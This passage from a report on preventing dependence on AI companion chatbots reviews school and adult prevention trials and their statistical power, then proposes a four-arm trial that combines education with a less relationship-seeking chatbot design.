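The third session covers why people open the app. *Using Machine-Learning and Network Analysis to Investigate the Risk Factors* found that using AI for escape or company predicted dependence better than the amount of use did. The study surveyed people only once, so dependence may have shaped their motives. The paper recommends teaching people other ways to cope instead of trying to eliminate their AI use.

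Each pupil would write down a specific plan, such as texting a cousin when upset after ten at night. There is some evidence that texting a person would help. Li, Folk and colleagues (2026), in *Is a Random Human Peer Better Than a Highly Supportive Chatbot*, assigned 296 first-year university students to text a chatbot, text another student or write a short journal entry every day for two weeks. The chatbot followed principles from relationship science, but texting it did not bring the same benefits as texting a randomly chosen student.

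The researchers gave those students someone to text, though, and many young people who confide in chatbots say they have no one. A course that only asks pupils to name a friend would not help the loneliest of them. The school could copy the experiment by pairing up volunteers for a few weeks, and give everyone the name of a counsellor and a helpline that is open at night.

### Everyone, people at risk and people already dependent

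Universal prevention gives every pupil the same course. Targeted prevention is for people at higher risk because of their circumstances or because they show early signs of a problem. People who are already dependent need treatment.

A large German trial shows why the distinction matters. In *Cognitive Behavioral Therapy vs Media Literacy for Prevention of Gaming Disorder*, Lindenberg, Kewitz and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 1,793 pupils in 44 secondary schools to one of two courses, each with four 90-minute sessions. One taught media literacy, including privacy settings and the risks and benefits of gaming. The other used methods from cognitive behavioural therapy, which helps people change unhelpful thoughts and habits, to train pupils to solve problems and manage emotions.

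A year later, the two groups as a whole had similar scores for compulsive gaming and internet use. But among the 205 pupils at high risk when the trial began, those who had learned the skills did better:

| High-risk pupils' average score | Skills course | Media literacy course |
|---|---|---|
| Before the course | 23.7 | 23.7 |
| Just after it | 20.3 | 18.5 |
| 4 months later | 16.3 | 19.0 |
| 12 months later | 14.7 | 17.7 |

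The final difference has an effect size of 0.30. It appeared only after the course had ended, perhaps because pupils needed time to use the skills. A trial that stopped at the last lesson would have favoured media literacy, if anything. Pupils overall also liked the media literacy course more, so feedback forms may be a poor basis for choosing a programme.

The large fall in both groups is weak evidence that the teaching worked, because people selected for high scores tend to score lower the next time and the trial had no untaught group for comparison. The skills course also did better than the information course on only one of several questionnaires about compulsive use, and the researchers registered the trial after they had begun collecting data. Even so, this is one of the few long trials to compare skills with information directly.

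For AI companions, the harder task is to find the people at risk. In a survey of 39,761 pupils in Ontario, uOttawa researchers found that one in five had used AI for emotional needs. These pupils were significantly more likely to have serious emotional problems, feel isolated and doubt that they mattered to others. But selecting everyone who uses AI this way would put a fifth of pupils on a special course, including many whom the habit doesn't harm. A better screening questionnaire would ask whether pupils had tried to cut down and failed, or had stopped seeing people.

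Someone who is already dependent usually doesn't need to be told. One user quoted in *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (2026) had repeatedly deleted their ChatGPT account and still couldn't stop. Deleting apps worked for some users but not others. Some replaced the chatbot with writing, drawing or roleplay with real people, and others said spending time on real relationships helped. These accounts come from people who chose to post online, but they suggest that the right substitute depends on what the chatbot provides.

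Dependent users may need a counsellor who can treat any depression or anxiety, help them gradually cut down their AI use and see them again after a relapse. Information can help them find one. *Addicted to AI?*, a study of trainee teachers, warns that AI literacy lessons without training in self-control could make people more confident in using AI without making them less dependent on it.

### The Hong Kong trial

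Experiments on AI dependence are rare. *A scoping review on the mental health harms of LLM-based chatbots* found that 19 of 36 studies were correlational and that the field lacked proper experiments. *How Consistent Friendlike Conversation with AI Companions Influences Our Attitudes and Perceptions* found no significant difference in dependency between people who had friendly chats with AI and people who kept a journal. But the study tested how using a chatbot affected about 50 people, and did not teach them about dependence.

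Chen, Hu and Liu (2026), in *Guiding Adolescents’ Appropriate Use of AI for Emotional Support*, plan to teach 300 students how to use AI for emotional support and compare them with a control group of 200, tracking both groups for several months. The trial is due to end in December 2027.

Its main outcomes are students' self-reported feelings and their grades. The registry entry lists no measure of dependence. If the lessons encourage students to turn to AI more often, their mood could improve while they become more dependent, and the main results would show only the improvement.

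Encouraging such use could do harm. *Generative AI Use and Loneliness* (Fréget, Reshef and Senik, 2026) registered a trial in which French adults were either asked to have personal conversations with AI every day for 28 days or left to carry on as usual. *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports the results for 12,365 people. Those asked to talk to AI enjoyed the conversations, but they became lonelier and less satisfied with life than the control group, ate more meals alone and spent less time with friends and family. The trial was designed to detect an effect as small as 0.06, so the harm may be slight. It also gave people no guidance on safe use, which the Hong Kong lessons might provide.

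The Hong Kong trial could also miss a real effect because of its size. With the usual 5% significance threshold and an 80% chance of detecting a real effect, the smallest effect a trial can reliably detect is roughly:

smallest detectable d = 2.8 × √(1/taught students + 1/control students)

If a computer assigns each student separately, the smallest effect the trial could reliably detect is 2.8 × √(1/300 + 1/200) = 0.26 standard deviations. Many of the better school courses on other subjects had effects of about that size or smaller.

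The calculation changes if whole classes are assigned together. Classmates share teachers and friends, so their answers tend to be similar, and each extra student from the same class adds less information. Suppose there are four classes of 125, and the correlation between classmates' answers is 0.05. The design effect, which measures how much information the trial loses, is:

1 + (125 − 1) × 0.05 = 7.2

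The 500 students then provide only as much information as about 69 students assigned individually, and the smallest detectable effect rises to almost 0.7. Even this is optimistic, because with two classes in each group, one unusually good teacher could produce a large difference. In a test that accounts for having so few classes, the smallest detectable effect is more than 1.3.

It's unclear which calculation applies. The registry entry gives the student as the unit of randomisation, but it also describes the treatment as clustered and lists four classes. It leaves the smallest detectable effect blank. Perhaps the researchers will assign students individually within each class. That would avoid most of the loss, but taught students could pass the advice on to friends in the control group, which would make the lessons look less effective.

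### A stronger trial

A stronger trial would test education and a design change together. It would recruit people who use AI for emotional support and show early signs of dependence, then randomly assign them to four groups. Half would take the new course, and half would take a comparison course of the same length on another subject. Within each half, some would keep the usual AI companion and others would get a version designed to encourage a relationship less.

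Recruiting ordinary pupils would make the trial impractically large. In the German trial, 11.4% of pupils were at high risk, and the skills course lowered their scores by 3 points more than media literacy did. If nobody else had benefited, the average difference across all pupils would have been 0.34 points, an effect size of about 0.04. A trial would need about 9,800 people in each group to detect that reliably.

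Among people at risk, an effect of 0.20 is a more reasonable target. If 400 people in each of the four groups finished the trial, it could detect a difference of that size between any two groups. If 23% dropped out over a year, as in Germany, the researchers would have to recruit about 2,100 people. Finding that many in schools might mean screening more than 18,000 pupils, so it would be easier to start with adults.

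The main outcome should be a score on a dependence scale, but the existing scales need improvement. *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026) found that several standard questions did not clearly separate young adults who considered themselves dependent on AI from those who didn't. The typical person in both groups gave the lowest possible answer when asked whether they found their use hard to control. Researchers would need to test a scale on people receiving help for dependence before relying on it.

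Usage logs would help researchers check what people say about themselves. The logs should record how often and how late at night someone uses a chatbot, and whether they return after deciding to stop. They also need to cover every chatbot on the person's devices, or a user who switched apps would appear to have recovered. Logs alone aren't enough, though. *Companionship-oriented conversational AI use and loneliness among community-dwelling older adults* points out that people with similar amounts of use may be casually enjoying a chatbot or relying on it as a central way to manage their emotions.

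Participants could also donate some of their conversations, which coders could score with Nguyen and colleagues' taxonomy without knowing who had taken the course. The trial could also use the measure from *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026), in which participants said whether they would turn to AI, and whether they would turn to a person, in a range of situations. The trial should measure loneliness too, since a programme that reduced dependence by leaving people with nobody to talk to would be a failure.

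The researchers should take these measurements before the course, just after it, and six and twelve months later. If the last booster is in month six, only the twelve-month result can show whether the effect lasts without further teaching.

To make the design change, researchers would need either a company's cooperation or a companion built on a public model, like the one Kirk and colleagues used. The change should be moderate, and participants should know in advance that it may happen. The researchers would also need to watch for distress and have counsellors available.

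Such a trial could measure how far education offsets the effect of the product's design. Suppose these were the average dependence scores after twelve months:

| | Comparison course | New course |
|---|---|---|
| Usual companion | 20 | 18 |
| Less relationship-seeking companion | 17 | 16 |

The usual design raises scores by 3 points among people who did not take the new course (20 − 17). The course lowers scores by 2 points among people who keep the usual companion (20 − 18), so it offsets two-thirds of what the design adds. If the course lowered scores by only 0.3 points, it would offset a tenth.
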